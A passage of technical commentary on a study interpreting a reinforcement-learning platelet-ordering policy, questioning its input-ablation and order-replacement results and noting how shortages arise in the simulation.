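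These figures depend on the choice of zero, which is a real stock level and not a neutral value. An agent that observes no fresh platelets should, if anything, order more and run out less often. The large increase may come from the network's response to unfamiliar inputs, such as no fresh stock in the middle of the week. Replacing the input with values drawn from the visited states and recalculating the probability could test this.

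Disconnecting the pending-order input has no effect. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to infer what it needs from the stock levels. The timing of the simulation offers a simpler explanation. Each order arrives and counts as fresh stock before the agent places the next one, so there is probably nothing pending when it decides.

Gross also changes the policy's actions directly. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 affects 11.8% of the reachable states, but only lowers the chance of running out from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when stock is plentiful. The agent may also rarely visit these states, since the 11.8% counts all reachable states equally. In either case, a plot of order size would show a large change that barely affects the chance of running out.

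The same calculation can show how shortages develop. In about half of them, stock stays at 5 units or more until a single surge in demand empties the shelves, so staff would get no warning from low stock.

This kind of analysis needs a complete model of the environment with a manageable number of states, which few real systems have. With only a simulator, an analyst can estimate the same probabilities from repeated runs with and without the altered input, although rare events such as shortages take many runs to measure.
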